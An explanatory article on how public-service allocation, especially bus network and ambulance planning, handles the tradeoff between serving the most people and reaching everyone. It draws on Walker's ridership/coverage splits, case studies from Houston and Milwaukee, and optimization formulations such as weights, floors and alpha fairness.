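# How AI systems that allocate public services can state their equity tradeoffs

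## Why can a public service not serve the most people and reach everyone on the same budget?

Bus networks, ambulance cover, public housing and street repair all run on budgets too small to give every resident everything, so somebody has to decide who gets how much. Allocation systems, which are software that makes or advises on these decisions, now do part of that work. Some draw up bus routes or pick sites for ambulance stations, and others put applicants in order on a waiting list. Each system includes a judgment about fairness, which is how far a service should favour people who are cheap to reach over people who are expensive to reach. A public body can make that judgment openly or leave it hidden in the software.

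*Basics*, a post on transit consultant Jarrett Walker's blog Human Transit, explains the problem with a fictional town that has 18 buses. Most of the town's homes, jobs and other destinations cluster around a few main roads, and the rest are scattered, as in most towns. If the planner puts all 18 buses on the busy roads, buses come often and many people ride, but residents of the emptier districts face a long walk or have no service at all. If the planner instead runs a route down every street at the same cost, everyone lives near a stop, but buses come so rarely that few people are willing to wait for them.

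Transit planners call the concentrated kind ridership service and the spread-out kind coverage service. High ridership reduces driving, lowers the subsidy per passenger and lets a city grow denser without heavy congestion. Coverage gives a lifeline to people who cannot drive, and it gives every district some service. Walker's firm asks agencies to choose a percentage split between the two, but Human Transit says "There is no technical answer" to what that split should be.

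Readers of the post fairly objected that a real coverage network would still run more buses on the main streets than on the back ones, and that many routes serve both goals to some extent. One reader who knew small transit systems pointed out that a town with a single bus on its main road has no service to move elsewhere, and that its officials may mistake this bare minimum for a ridership policy. Walker answered a similar complaint by saying that a bigger budget is still a fixed budget. The two maps are extremes and real towns sit somewhere between them, but moving a bus from one street to another still takes it off the first.

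### Where the conflict comes from

Part of it is arithmetic. Another post in Human Transit's *Basics* series sets out what drives the cost of a bus line: the number of buses it needs goes up with how often they come, up with the length of the line, and down with their speed. For a line that runs in both directions,

buses needed = 2 × length × buses per hour each way ÷ speed.

Suppose the 18 buses average 12 miles an hour, including stops. Together they cover 216 miles every hour. That is enough to run a bus every five minutes in each direction on 9 miles of main road, or every half hour in each direction on 54 miles of streets. Covering six times as many miles makes buses a sixth as frequent, however the timetable is arranged.

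The two goals conflict because population density is uneven. If people lived evenly across a town and each extra bus per hour attracted fewer new riders than the one before, spreading the buses out would also carry the most riders. But a mile of bus line through a neighbourhood twice as dense costs the same and passes twice as many people. Walker reckons that ridership in the denser neighbourhood is often more than double, because parking is scarcer in dense places and people without cars tend to move there.

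Frequency may make this conflict worse. A more frequent bus shortens the wait, makes it practical to change lines, and limits the damage when a vehicle breaks down. Human Transit treats these as three separate gains that multiply each other, up to a point. It supports this with a plot of bus routes from a number of US agencies, in which the frequent routes carry more riders per unit of cost, even though doubling the frequency doubles the cost. But as Walker says, agencies put frequent buses where they expect them to fill, and doubling the frequency of a particular line usually lowers its riders per unit of cost at first. So the plot doesn't show how much of the difference is due to frequency and how much to the neighbourhood. Either way, uneven density is enough to produce the conflict.

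### The same conflict in emergency care

Iceland has fewer than four people per square kilometre, and most of them live in the southwest. In *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland*, Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues (2023) used the locations of 45,394 top-priority emergencies to work out which of 21 airfields should house helicopters. They solved each version of the problem with two different formulas. One counted only the emergencies that a helicopter could reach within a time limit. The other also penalised long response times for people beyond the limit.

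With two bases and a 45-minute limit, the simple counting formula put the second helicopter at Sauðárkrókur, which left the whole east of the country largely uncovered. The formula with the penalty put it farther east, at Grímsstaðir. The two formulas chose the same bases in 11 of 18 set-ups, including the one the team thought most likely in practice, with two bases and a 60-minute limit.

Grímsstaðir is a farm settlement with a harsh climate and no infrastructure for a base, and the existing base at Reykjavík is almost certain to stay. A second base at Akureyri, a town with a hospital, would bring 94.2% of emergencies within an hour's reach. A second base at Egilsstaðir would bring only 88.5% within reach, but it would help people in the east, who have little advanced emergency care nearby. Gunnarsson and colleagues recommend Reykjavík plus either town. Choosing between the two requires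 a judgment about how much the east should count, which more computing would not provide.

*Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway* (van den Berg, Fiskerstrand and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice in the Vestfold region between backup for busy towns, where one ambulance may already be out on a call, and any cover at all for quiet rural areas.

A formula expected to favour poorly served areas can still favour areas that are already better served. *Ahead of the ambulance* (Overbeek, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) studies LIVES, a charity that sends trained volunteers to emergencies in Lincolnshire, England, and can afford to train only some of them further. The researchers chose trainees to maximise the chance that a volunteer arrives before the ambulance, and they expected this goal to favour the countryside, where ambulances are slow. Spending a one-year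 budget optimally raised the chance from 16.9% to 22.8%, but the gains went mainly to denser areas, where the chance was already higher.

The program favored volunteers in towns for several reasons. Ambulances in Lincolnshire are slow nearly everywhere, so volunteers often arrive first even in towns, where they also have far more emergencies within range. The volunteers the program chose differed most from those it passed over in how often they were available, 7.7% of the time against 2.3%. The team also tried a rule that trains the volunteers with the fewest colleagues nearby, and it delivered 80% less improvement. Overbeek and colleagues offer that gap as a rough guide to the "price of fairness", the total benefit that a service gives up for a more even division. The estimate is probably too high, because the rule almost entirely ignores availability. A plan that considered both remoteness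 and availability should give up less.

### Efficiency, coverage and equity

Efficiency is how much good a service does in total for its budget, such as the number of riders carried or emergencies reached in time. Coverage is how many people or places have some service within a set distance or time. Equity is fairness in how the service is divided between people.

Transit planners and ambulance planners use "coverage" to mean nearly opposite things. In transit, it means running a bus near everyone, even where few people ride. Ambulance planners usually weight each place by its number of emergencies, so a plan with "maximum coverage" serves cities first. *Fairness and Efficiency*, a paper on siting ambulance stations, therefore classes maximum coverage under efficiency and notes that it gives city centres better cover than suburbs. A claim that a system "maximises coverage" is unclear unless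 it states what is being counted.

Coverage, in the transit sense, is only one idea of equity among several. *On Equity in Providing Public Services* lists four principles by which a city might call its services fair: equal payments, equal outputs, equal inputs and equal satisfaction of demand. These principles can conflict. If every resident of Walker's town gets the same hours of bus service (equal inputs), most of the buses run on the main roads, because most of the residents live there. If every resident gets the same wait (equal outputs), the buses are spread thinly across the town. The paper attributes such conflicts to the different values behind the principles and concludes that choosing between them is a matter for politics. Equity also depends on where people live. If the town's poorest residents live in apartments along the main roads, the ridership network may well serve them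 better than an hourly bus on every street.

Planners can have a program called an optimizer make this choice. It searches, within given limits, for the plan that makes a formula, called the objective function, as large or as small as possible. A weight is a number in that formula that sets how much one goal counts relative to another. A floor is a minimum level of service that every plan must meet. The Pareto frontier is the set of plans that nobody can improve on one goal without doing worse on another.

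Serving the most people conflicts with reaching everyone only once a service is on the frontier, and many services are not. *Current realities versus theoretical optima* compared hospital locations in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania with 7,500 simulated sets of locations for each country. In Kenya, Malawi and Tanzania, some of the simulated maps narrowed the gap in travel time between the poorest and the least poor tenth of the population without lengthening the average journey, while keeping 75% to 90% of the hospitals where they were. Moving even a tenth of a country's hospitals would be enormously expensive, but a planner who blames an unfair service on the tradeoff ought to show first that the service is on the frontier.

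### Software that does the dividing

Optimizers are the oldest kind of allocation system and, at least in principle, the easiest to examine, because the tradeoff is set by the objective function and its constraints. Transit agencies can buy them ready-made. Roman (2026), in *ioki Enters U.S. Market With Transit Planning, On-Demand Mobility Technology*, reported in November that the European company ioki was bringing its network optimization software to the United States, with Georgetown University as its first customer there.

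Scoring systems give each person or job a number, and the agency serves the list from the top until the money runs out. A housing authority might rank applicants this way, and a city might rank broken pavements for repair. The tradeoff between serving the most people and reaching everyone depends on which factors earn points and how many points each one earns.

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary words. They can advise staff or draft a plan themselves, and there may be no formula to check afterwards. Their recent uses in transit are mostly advisory. *Optibus Launches AI Agent Designed Specifically for Public Transit Operations* (Haynes, 2026) describes a product that helps staff with schedules, driver assignments and decisions during the day.

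In Ohio, the Greater Dayton Regional Transit Authority is testing an AI tool that lets employees query its ridership and ticketing data without a specialist analyst. According to Planetizen's *This Ohio town is using AI to speed up transit analysis* (2026), the tool took five minutes to correctly identify which routes riders had transferred from to reach key commuter routes, a task that normally takes a lot of manual work. The agency is also examining route ridership to support a network redesign, though the testing so far concerns accuracy. The tool does not allocate service itself, but ticketing data cover only people who already ride and omit residents who have no bus. A redesign based on such data alone would therefore favor high ridership over reaching everyone.

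The MIT Transit Lab is at an earlier stage. Brehm (2026), in *MIT Transit Lab to develop an AI platform for public transit agencies*, describes a three-year project, with $2.1 million from Google's philanthropic arm, to build a Public Transit Intelligence Hub for transit control rooms. Planetizen's *MIT to create AI-powered hub for public transportation companies* (2026) adds that the hub will combine predictive models, optimizers and a language model, and will leave the decisions and their tradeoffs to the staff. Awad Abdelhalim, who directs the project, says the goal "isn't to automate those decisions". But a suggestion to hold a bus so that some passengers can make a connection delays other riders, and a dispatcher in a hurry may accept it without considering that tradeoff.

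Cities made such choices by routine long before they had software for it. William Lucy and Kenneth Mladenka, who wrote for American city administrators in the late 1970s, found that officials rarely analysed who got how much of a service and relied instead on rules of thumb. Most officials said fairness meant either equal service for everyone or responding to residents' demands, and some did not notice that the two could conflict. Fairfax County, Virginia, gave each of its eight districts a roughly equal share of every parks bond issue, regardless of need, because that made voters more likely to approve the money. Richmond swept streets anywhere from once a week to once every three months, depending on how dirty regular inspections found them. Atlanta swept each residential street every two or three weeks, based on a single inspection more than a year old. Lucy and Mladenka thought that every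 pattern of service reflects some conception of equity, even if nobody has stated it.

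## How do transit agencies state their split between ridership and coverage?

An agency can state its choice in one sentence that gives the percentage of its budget for ridership service and the percentage for coverage. *Purpose-Driven Public Transport*, a paper Walker presented at a conference in 2007 and published in 2008, explains how to choose the percentages. Planners sort the buses they already run by purpose. Then they show the public two contrasting networks, and elected officials decide the percentages. Walker based the method on his consulting work for North American agencies, including those in Salem, Oregon, and San Antonio, Texas.

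He argues for a number largely because he wants politicians to make the value judgment and planners to draw the routes. He thinks politicians gain from this too, because a published policy protects them from the charge of favouring one district over another. If a resident of a thinly populated suburb complains about an hourly bus, the agency can reply that few people there would ride even a good service, so any service the suburb gets comes out of the coverage share, which the agency has divided fairly among all such places. A resident who wants more can campaign for a bigger coverage share or for local money to top up the service.

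That reply is only as good as the sorting behind it, and the sorting takes more judgment than a round percentage suggests.

### Service against density

Walker graphs the possible policies, with the density of homes and jobs on the horizontal axis and the amount of service on the vertical axis. A coverage policy is a flat line because every district gets the same modest service, except where so few people live that nobody asks for a bus.

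Under a ridership policy (Walker uses the Australian word "patronage"), the amount of service starts at zero and curves upward as density rises. Walker took this shape from a 1998 study of western US cities by Robert Spillar and Scott Rutherford. Few people rode below about 12 homes per hectare, so a strict ridership policy would run nothing there except an occasional school bus. Between 12 and 49 homes per hectare, each household rode more as density rose, so ridership per hectare climbed much faster than density. Above 49 homes per hectare, ridership keeps climbing steeply, but in a straight line, because people in very dense places can walk to much of what they need.

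Walker places a policy between ridership and coverage that provides service in direct proportion to density. He calls it the "equity policy" but warns that advocates of equity don't always use the word this way. The policy gives every resident the same amount of service, which is the principle of equal inputs.

A made-up town shows how far apart the lines are. It has three neighbourhoods of equal area, with 10, 20 and 40 homes per hectare, and can afford 105 bus-hours a day (a bus-hour is one bus on the road for an hour). In this example, ridership is negligible in the sparsest neighbourhood and grows with the square of density in the other two.

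| Policy | 10 homes per hectare | 20 homes per hectare | 40 homes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 35 bus-hours | 35 bus-hours | 35 bus-hours |
| Proportional ("equity") | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Ridership | 0 | 21 | 84 |

The ridership row uses a rule of thumb that allocates service according to demand. A planner strictly maximising ridership would keep moving buses until one more bus-hour attracted the same number of new riders everywhere. The resulting split depends on how quickly the number of new riders per added bus-hour falls as service increases. If that number never fell, all 105 hours would go to the densest neighbourhood.

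The proportional line looks like a natural compromise, and Walker thinks most Australian states were following something like it without saying so. In Sydney's outer suburbs, planners considered half a passenger per kilometre a good result for a bus route, while in the dense inner terraces the figure was two or more. This policy leads to crowded buses in the inner city and empty ones at the edge. Walker finds it simpler to divide the money and let each part pursue its own goal without compromise.

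In practice, a split may give much the same result as a proportional allocation. If the made-up town allocates 60% of its bus-hours (63) by the ridership curve and spreads the other 40% (42) evenly, the three neighbourhoods get about 14, 27 and 64 bus-hours, which is close to the proportional row. A board may still prefer the split because it can see how many hours would move between ridership and coverage if it changed the percentages.

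### Sorting the buses that already run

An agency has to work out its current split between ridership and coverage before anyone can discuss changing it. Planners divide each route into segments, because a route with a busy inner stretch often has a quiet outer end, and then apply two tests in a fixed order.

The first is a thought experiment about whether the segment would still exist if the agency cared only about ridership. Planners answer mainly by looking at the load, the average number of passengers on board along the segment. They don't use the number who board there, because a bus can run full down a motorway without picking anybody up. A segment that carries more people per unit of service than the system average generally counts as ridership service. If the load doesn't settle the question, planners consider the segment's potential. A straight route on a fast main road, with dense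 development and good walking access within 400 metres, has potential even if few people ride it now. So does a segment that ends at a major destination or links other busy lines.

If the segment fails the ridership test, planners ask whether removing it would leave a significant number of residents or jobs more than 400 metres from any service. If so, it is coverage service. Most service that fails both tests is overlap, where several quiet routes run along the same street into the centre. Some exists because of political pressure, which Walker accepts as long as the agency labels it "discretionary" and keeps it small. Measuring overlap can also be useful in itself. In Salem, it showed the board how much it was spending to spare riders a change of buses on the way downtown, when that money could have paid for more frequent service.

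An agency's reported split depends on whether it tests for ridership or coverage first. In the made-up town with 14, 27 and 64 bus-hours, an agency that maximised ridership would serve both of the denser neighbourhoods, so all 91 of their hours count as ridership and only the 14 hours in the sparse neighbourhood count as coverage. The agency reports a split of 87% ridership and 13% coverage. If planners instead start by setting aside a basic network that reaches everyone, at 14 hours per neighbourhood, and count only the added frequency as ridership, the same service is 60% ridership and 40% coverage.

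Walker says that both methods are valid but give different answers, and he asks only that an agency stick to one. He puts ridership first because most routes then count entirely as ridership or entirely as coverage, which leaves planners less to divide and lets them show the split on a map. He also doubts that anyone can sensibly split a route by frequency or time of day. Morning commuters also need a bus home, so an evening bus that looks empty may be supporting morning ridership.

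These are good reasons, but the choice of counting method can influence a board's view of its service. A board told that coverage is 13% may well feel it should do more for the outskirts, while at 40% it might feel it had done plenty. Nobody can compare two cities' percentages without knowing how each city counted.

Routes that serve both ridership and coverage complicate the split. The Milwaukee County Transit System (MCTS) argues in its *Choices Report* (2026) that an agency cannot pursue both goals with the same dollar. That is true of each additional dollar, but the division of existing spending depends partly on how routes are classified. A full bus on a main road is often also the only bus for people who live nearby, yet the counting rule assigns it to ridership alone. The split is therefore more useful for deciding where to move money than for describing what each bus does.

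Two weaknesses in the tests matter more if software does the sorting. First, an agency that scraps its emptiest routes raises its system average, so a middling segment that passed last year can fail this year without losing a passenger. Second, the 400-metre test is applied to one segment at a time. If two quiet routes run a couple of streets apart, neither is anyone's sole service, so both count as overlap, even though cutting both would strand the neighbourhood. An experienced planner would spot this, but a program that applied the test literally would not.

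### Putting the choice to the public

Once the agency knows its current split, Walker has it draft two complete networks, one leaning towards ridership and the other coverage. He reports that people who had no patience for the abstract terms understood the choice as soon as they saw the maps. Presenting two plans also answered the usual complaint that the agency had already made up its mind, and managers told their staff to show no preference.

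The maps also let people state their preference as a percentage. If one network is 60% ridership and the other 40%, a participant can pick either, ask for something halfway, or say that even the ridership network should go further, to 70% or more. Staff tally the answers and pass them to the elected officials, who decide. Walker asks people to think in steps of 10 points because the sorting is too rough for anything finer. Even steps of 10 are meaningful only when everyone uses the same rule, since the order of the tests alone moved the made-up town's split by 27 points.

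The two maps also set the range, and people who like compromise will tend to choose the middle of it. The middle is 50% if the maps show 60% and 40% networks, but 70% if they show 90% and 50% networks. Walker lets participants go beyond either end, which helps, but the planners who choose the maps still have a good deal of influence over the result, however neutral they are in the meeting.

Some agencies describe their split in words. The City of Greensboro, North Carolina's *Explore the Draft Plan* says that the draft puts most of its resources into high-ridership service and provides more coverage than the city's ridership concept did. The figures beside this description are more useful, because a resident can't check "most" against a timetable. They also show that coverage can rise by one measure and fall by another. The share of residents near any bus service would rise from 52% to 59%,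 while the share of jobs near any service would fall from 64% to 61%.

### Reno, Houston and Winnipeg

Jarrett Walker's *Policy*, an undated page from his firm, traces the first policy of this kind to Reno, Nevada, in 2005. The board of the area's Regional Transportation Commission adopted a percentage split between services justified by ridership and services justified by coverage. The firm describes the policy as still in force, both in the long-range regional plan and as a criterion for short-term planning, but does not give the percentages. Reno is decent evidence that a board can keep such a rule for years, but the page doesn't show whether the bus service follows it.

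The famous case is Houston's transit agency, METRO. By the usual account, it was spending about 55% of its bus resources on ridership service and 45% on coverage, and its board chose to move to 80% and 20%. METRO's stated reasons were that local bus ridership had declined, the network had not kept up with the region's growth, and buses and trains needed to connect better. It consulted the public from May 2013 to February 2015 and switched to the new network in August 2015.

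According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the number of people living within half a mile of frequent service was forecast to rise by 117% and the number of jobs by 56%. Ridership would grow by 20% within a few years, or 30,000 to 40,000 more riders a day. METRO expected to need only a small increase in its operating budget, and 94% of existing riders would still be able to board at their current stop.

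METRO's plan could take 25 points of its budget away from coverage and inconvenience only 6% of its riders partly because its routes overlapped. The agency planned to cut routes that ran within a quarter or half mile of each other and to send fewer buses through downtown. If the old 45% coverage share included some of that duplication, real coverage fell by less than 25 points. The 6% figure is also low because it counts existing riders, who cluster on the busy routes that a ridership network keeps, and leaves out people who have a bus nearby but seldom use it.

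Milwaukee's planners used a similar measure in 2019, when they offered the public a "60 percent" and an "80 percent" high-frequency network. Kilmer (2019) reported that the first would maintain 97% of riders' existing service and the second 95%, so by that measure the more frequent network would lose only two more points of existing service. Counting all residents within walking distance of service would be a stricter test and closer to what coverage means.

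It is hard to tell whether Houston got the 20% ridership increase it forecast. METRO opened two light rail lines a few months before the bus redesign, which complicates any before-and-after comparison, and the pandemic arrived less than five years later. Peter Eccles of the advocacy group LINK Houston told Houston Landing that ridership across buses and trains had returned to its pre-pandemic level, but that recovery doesn't show whether the forecast for 2015 was right.

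Newer figures help test the narrower claim that frequency attracts riders. According to LINK Houston's *Equity in Transit 2025* (2025), METRO made 16 routes more frequent, and ridership grew 5% overall and 8% on local buses. LINK Houston also counted 7,000 more weekday METRO riders in April 2025 than a year before. It credits the added frequency, which is probably partly right, but transit ridership was still recovering from the pandemic, so some of those riders might have come back anyway.

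Winnipeg, Canada, overhauled its bus network in mid-2025, and people were still arguing about the results a year later. Brodbeck (2026) argued in the newspaper column *Fewer taking bus after system overhaul; city hall needs to fix issues* that the new network had failed to deliver what the city promised. Officials pointed to positive feedback from some riders, and to changes in federal immigration policy and fare evasion.

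The officials' explanations can be tested. Federal immigration policy applies to every Canadian city, so if it caused the drop, ridership should also have fallen in comparable cities that kept their old routes. Fare evasion would lower the figures only if the city counts riders by their fares, and sensors on bus doors would avoid that problem. Without such checks, neither the drop in ridership nor the officials' explanations show whether the redesign failed.

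Forecasts of ridership will always be open to this kind of dispute because many other things affect whether people take the bus. Access, the number of jobs or other destinations a person can reach within a set time, is easier to measure. A planner can calculate it from the timetable, the street map and the locations of those destinations. MCTS describes access as a measure of what people could do rather than a prediction of what they will do. An agency that promises to increase access can be held to that promise on the day the new timetable starts.

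### Milwaukee's two maps

MCTS is in the middle of this process now. The state has frozen the agency's main source of operating money while costs have kept rising, and Wardell (2026), in *MCTS introduces new transit network concepts as it deals with financial challenges*, quoted an agency official who expected the deficit to reach $40 million in 2031. MCTS (2026) calculated that running 25% less service would balance the budget from 2028 to 2030. Walker's firm then drew two networks of that size, which would cost the same to run. Walker (2026), in *Milwaukee*, explained that one is meant to protect as much ridership as possible by keeping frequent service where demand is highest, and the other is meant to keep bus service for everyone who has it today.

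Kilmer (2026), in *See The Drastic MCTS Redesign Concepts*, reported the figures that the firm presented to county supervisors in September.

| | Ridership concept | Coverage concept |
|---|---|---|
| Routes (44 today) | 21 | 43 |
| Typical wait between buses | 15 minutes on the main grid | 30 to 60 minutes on most routes |
| Residents more than half a mile from a route | 30% | 18% |
| Change in jobs reachable within 45 minutes | 2% fewer | 37% fewer |

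The article also gives 51% for both networks, once as the share of residents near any route and once as the share near a frequent one. The figures are consistent only if 51% is the share of residents near frequent service under the ridership concept. That would leave another 19% near a less frequent bus and 30% near no bus.

The table shows the choice more clearly than a percentage could. Compared with the coverage map, the ridership map would leave another 12% of residents, over 100,000 people, more than half a mile from a bus, and it would put about 56% more jobs within reach. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much access to jobs a person thinks would justify leaving more residents far from a bus. Ricky Angueira, who presented the maps for Walker's firm, said the coverage network would be 37% less useful but would still provide "service for everybody". That overstates its reach,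 since 18% of residents would still be more than half a mile from a bus. Half a mile is about twice the 400 metres in Walker's original test, and the farther an agency thinks people will walk, the more coverage it can report from the same routes.

MCTS reported on 2 December that 48% of 2,357 survey respondents favoured the ridership concept, 29% favoured coverage and 22% wanted a balance. Frequent riders, occasional riders and people who never take the bus all chose ridership most often. So did people who used both regular routes and paratransit, the door-to-door vans for people whose disabilities keep them off ordinary buses. MCTS also reported that 63% preferred a shorter wait even if it meant a longer walk.

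These figures are shares of respondents, so the 48% is not a share of the budget. Someone who favours the ridership map may want 60% or 90% of the money spent on ridership. In July MCTS had called a percentage of the service budget "a particularly clear way" to set the balance, and the county board could still choose one when it gives its direction, due early in 2027. Supervisors can learn from the survey which way to move, but little about how far. The respondents were also volunteers, though MCTS says they broadly matched the county's demographics.

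Recent experience in Milwaukee gives some support to the case for frequency. The agency's previous redesign, in 2021, already favoured frequent routes. Since the autumn of 2024, MCTS has cut service by 14%, and ridership has fallen by 27%. Walker says that many routes on the grid went from a bus every 15 minutes to one every 20 and lost a notable number of riders. He thinks service becomes much less useful when buses run less often than every 15 minutes. The comparison starts from a peak, so part of the drop may have other causes. Still, ridership fell by nearly twice the percentage that service did, which is a warning about the coverage map, where most waits would be half an hour or more.

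The cut may not happen soon. The county has fully funded MCTS for 2027, so service will stay at its current level next year, and a new network could start in 2028. If an agency keeps a 60/40 split when it loses a quarter of its budget, it cuts a quarter from each side. Ridership routes can run a little less often, but a coverage network that already runs one bus an hour on each street can't cut frequency much further, so it starts to drop streets. Some residents then lose the service on their street even though the split hasn't changed.

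Milwaukee's published split between ridership and coverage leaves out paratransit. Walker's paper classes nearly all such on-demand service as coverage, but both Milwaukee maps count only ordinary buses and assume that the vans will keep running across the whole county. MCTS says that it provides more paratransit than federal law requires and will review the service after the new bus network is in place. Federal law ties the required paratransit area to the bus routes. If the county chose the ridership map and later cut paratransit to the legal minimum, some disabled residents at the edges of the county could lose both bus and van service, and the published split would not change.

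### Coverage and need

A split shows how an agency divides its resources, so two agencies could both spend 20% on coverage and get very different results. One might send its coverage buses to a suburb where most households own two cars, and the other to a trailer park where many own none. Both routes pass the 400-metre test, which counts residents and jobs regardless of who the residents are.

Walker's paper argues that the two motives for coverage, helping people who depend on the bus and giving every district its share, lead to broadly similar networks, with small exceptions.

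MCTS is more careful and maps the market for transit, meaning places where buses would fill, separately from need. The two maps overlap heavily. Low-income residents and households without cars are most numerous on the Near South Side and northwest of downtown, which include some of the densest parts of the county. Frequent buses there provide ridership service and also reach many of the people coverage is meant to serve.

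ABQ RIDE's *How would the Concepts change access?* compares two possible networks for Albuquerque, New Mexico, with the one the city ran in 2019. Under the high-ridership concept, residents of the most socially vulnerable neighbourhoods could reach 202% more jobs within 45 minutes, compared with 186% more for the average resident. Under the high-coverage concept, they could reach 88% more, compared with 69% for the average. The ridership network would therefore do far more for vulnerable neighbourhoods, but the coverage network would give them a slightly larger gain relative to the average resident (19 percentage points against 16). People could prefer different networks depending on whether they care more about vulnerable residents' access or about the gap between those residents and the average.

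Neighbourhood averages also hide differences between residents. A vulnerable neighbourhood can gain on average while some of its residents lose the only stop they can walk to, and access to jobs matters little to someone who has retired. In Milwaukee, most older residents live scattered across the county, between two and six miles from downtown. MCTS finds that older people mind long walks more than younger people do, and long waits less, so they often campaign for the slow, winding routes that a ridership network would cut first. A carless worker on the Near South Side and a retired person in an outer suburb may both have a strong claim to public help with getting around, but they would favour different route networks.

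## In what forms can a tradeoff be written into an optimizer?

A board can give planners a percentage and trust them to draw sensible routes. An optimizer compares thousands of plans, including many that no planner would draw, so it needs a rule that ranks any two of them. Analysts mostly use one of four forms for this rule: a weighted sum of the goals, a floor under one goal, a budget split, or a function that penalizes inequality. The form matters as much as the numbers in it, because two forms can lead to the same plan this year and very different plans after a budget cut. A weighted sum can also miss some good plans whatever weight the agency chooses.

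### The four forms

Suppose that each bus plan a town can afford has a number of daily boardings, R, and a percentage of residents who live near a bus, C.

With a weighted sum, the optimizer looks for the plan with the highest value of

R + w × C

where w is the weight, the number of boardings that one more percentage point of coverage is worth. Here the weight is also the exchange rate, which is how much of one goal a system gives up for one more unit of another. The optimizer accepts more coverage when it costs fewer than w boardings per point.

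With a floor, the optimizer maximises R among the plans where C is at least a minimum, F. No number of boardings can make up for coverage below F, and coverage above F adds nothing to the objective. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, point out that with most measures of fairness, an analyst can either maximise the measure itself or set a minimum for it while maximising something else.

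Under a budget split like the one Houston's board chose, the optimizer spends the ridership money to maximise R and the coverage money to maximise C. Nobody has to name an exchange rate between the two, but any split implies a weight, the one that would have made the resulting plan the best.

An inequality-averse function adds up the benefits that each person or district receives, counting the same gain for more when it goes to someone who has less. It trades one person's benefit against another's, while weights, floors and splits usually trade one total against another, such as boardings against coverage.

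### Why a fixed split is not a fixed weight

A hypothetical town has ten buses. If it puts x of them on ridership service, they carry 2,000√x boardings a day, so each added bus adds fewer boardings than the one before. Each remaining bus runs coverage service, which adds 5 percentage points of coverage and 100 boardings a day.

An 80/20 split puts eight buses on ridership and two on coverage, for about 5,860 boardings and 10 points of coverage. To find the implied weight, consider moving a little more service across. At eight buses, ridership service loses boardings at a rate of 1,000/√8, or about 354 per bus moved. The bus picks up 100 boardings in its new job, so the net loss is about 254 boardings for 5 points of coverage. In general,

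boardings given up per point of coverage = (1,000/√x − 100) ÷ 5

which comes to about 51 when x is 8.

If the fleet doubles to 20 buses and the split stays the same, 16 buses run ridership service and the formula gives 30 boardings per point of coverage. That is about two-fifths fewer than before, although the board has not changed its policy. If the fleet shrinks to five buses, the same split implies 80 boardings per point.

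With a budget of ten buses, the town could have reached the same plan with a weight of 51 boardings per point or a floor of 10 points of coverage. At every other budget in the table, the three policies give different plans. The table lists ridership buses first and coverage buses second.

| Fleet | Weight of 51 | 80/20 split | Floor of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 buses | 5 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
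| 10 buses | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| 20 buses | 8 and 12 | 16 and 4 | 18 and 2 |

With the fixed weight, a ninth ridership bus never adds enough ridership to justify the coverage lost, so all ten new buses go to coverage. In a cut, coverage disappears first. With the floor, ridership service instead gets all the new buses and takes the whole cut. A floor can also become impossible to meet. For example, a floor of 30 points would need six buses, so an optimizer with only five would report that no plan meets it.

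The example exaggerates the swing under a fixed weight because every coverage bus adds the same 5 points. In a real town the last few streets cost more to reach than the first, so a fixed weight would divide new money more evenly. But the split still implies a different weight at each budget, and board members who all vote for the ten-bus plan may disagree about what to do when money is tight.

Any of these responses to a changing budget can be reasonable. A board that wants both services to share good and bad years has a reason to choose the split, while one that thinks a point of coverage is worth the same number of riders every year should set a weight. Either board can ask staff for a table like this one before it votes.

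### A plan that no weight selects

Suppose a second town is choosing among three networks that cost the same. The last three columns of the table give each network's score, R + w × C, for three values of the weight w.

| Network | Boardings | Residents covered | w = 50 | w = 100 | w = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 50% | 12,500 | 15,000 | 17,500 |
| B | 7,000 | 70% | 10,500 | 14,000 | 17,500 |
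| C | 6,000 | 90% | 10,500 | 15,000 | 19,500 |

A wins at any weight below 100, C wins at any weight above it, and they tie at 100, with B 1,000 points behind. B beats A only if the weight is above 150 and beats C only if the weight is below 50, so it doesn't win at any weight. Yet B is on the Pareto frontier, since A covers fewer people and C has fewer boardings. With a coverage floor of 60%, the optimizer discards A and picks B over C because B has more boardings.

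A weighted sum never selects a plan that lies below the straight line between two other plans on a graph of boardings against coverage. B lies below the line from A to C, on which a network covering 70% of residents would carry 8,000 riders. A coverage floor of 70% does select B, and every plan on the frontier is the best one for some floor.

If every point of coverage is equally valuable, a town willing to give up 150 boardings per point for the 20 points between A and B should also accept the next 20 points, between B and C, at only 50 boardings each. But most of the last 20% of residents to be covered may own two cars, for example. The town may then care a great deal about reaching 70% of people and very little about going further, and no single weight expresses that view.

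A small change in a floor can cause a large change in the plan. If the town raises its floor from 70% to 71%, the optimizer switches to C and the town loses 1,000 boardings. An agency can guard against this by having the optimizer list the whole frontier and choosing from the list. *Modelling Effectiveness-Equity Trade-Offs in Public Service Delivery Systems*, a paper on dividing new books among library branches, did this in the early 1990s with two models that traced the tradeoff between total output and equity. But if an analyst builds the list by trying one weight after another, B will be missing from it, and nobody at the public meeting will know that B was possible.

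### Dividing one benefit among many people

Karsu and Morton (2015), in *Inequity averse optimisation in operational research*, give an example of a choice between people rather than between goals. An emergency facility that will serve three customers can go on one of two sites. The first site is 0, 5 and 5 units away from them, and the second is 3, 4 and 4 units away. The first has the shorter total distance, 10 against 11, but its farthest customers are 5 units away, against 4 for the second. Karsu and Morton say that there is no "objective" way to determine which site is better.

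Alpha fairness is a family of formulas that turns such a choice into a single number, α. If person i receives a benefit of u, the optimizer maximises

the sum over everyone of u^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α)

or, when α is 1, the sum of the logarithms of the benefits. A small gain for somebody counts in proportion to 1/u^α. A person with half as much benefit as another therefore counts equally when α is 0, twice as much when α is 1, and four times as much when α is 2. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters. Economists use the same parameter in the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality. Chen, Newton and Griffin (2025), in *Fair allocation strategies for opioid settlements*, note that for a given α, maximising alpha fairness and minimising the Atkinson index lead to the same mathematical problem. That equivalence depends on having a fixed total to share out, as they do. If the total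 can change, a plan that leaves everybody poorer can still improve the index by making them more equal.

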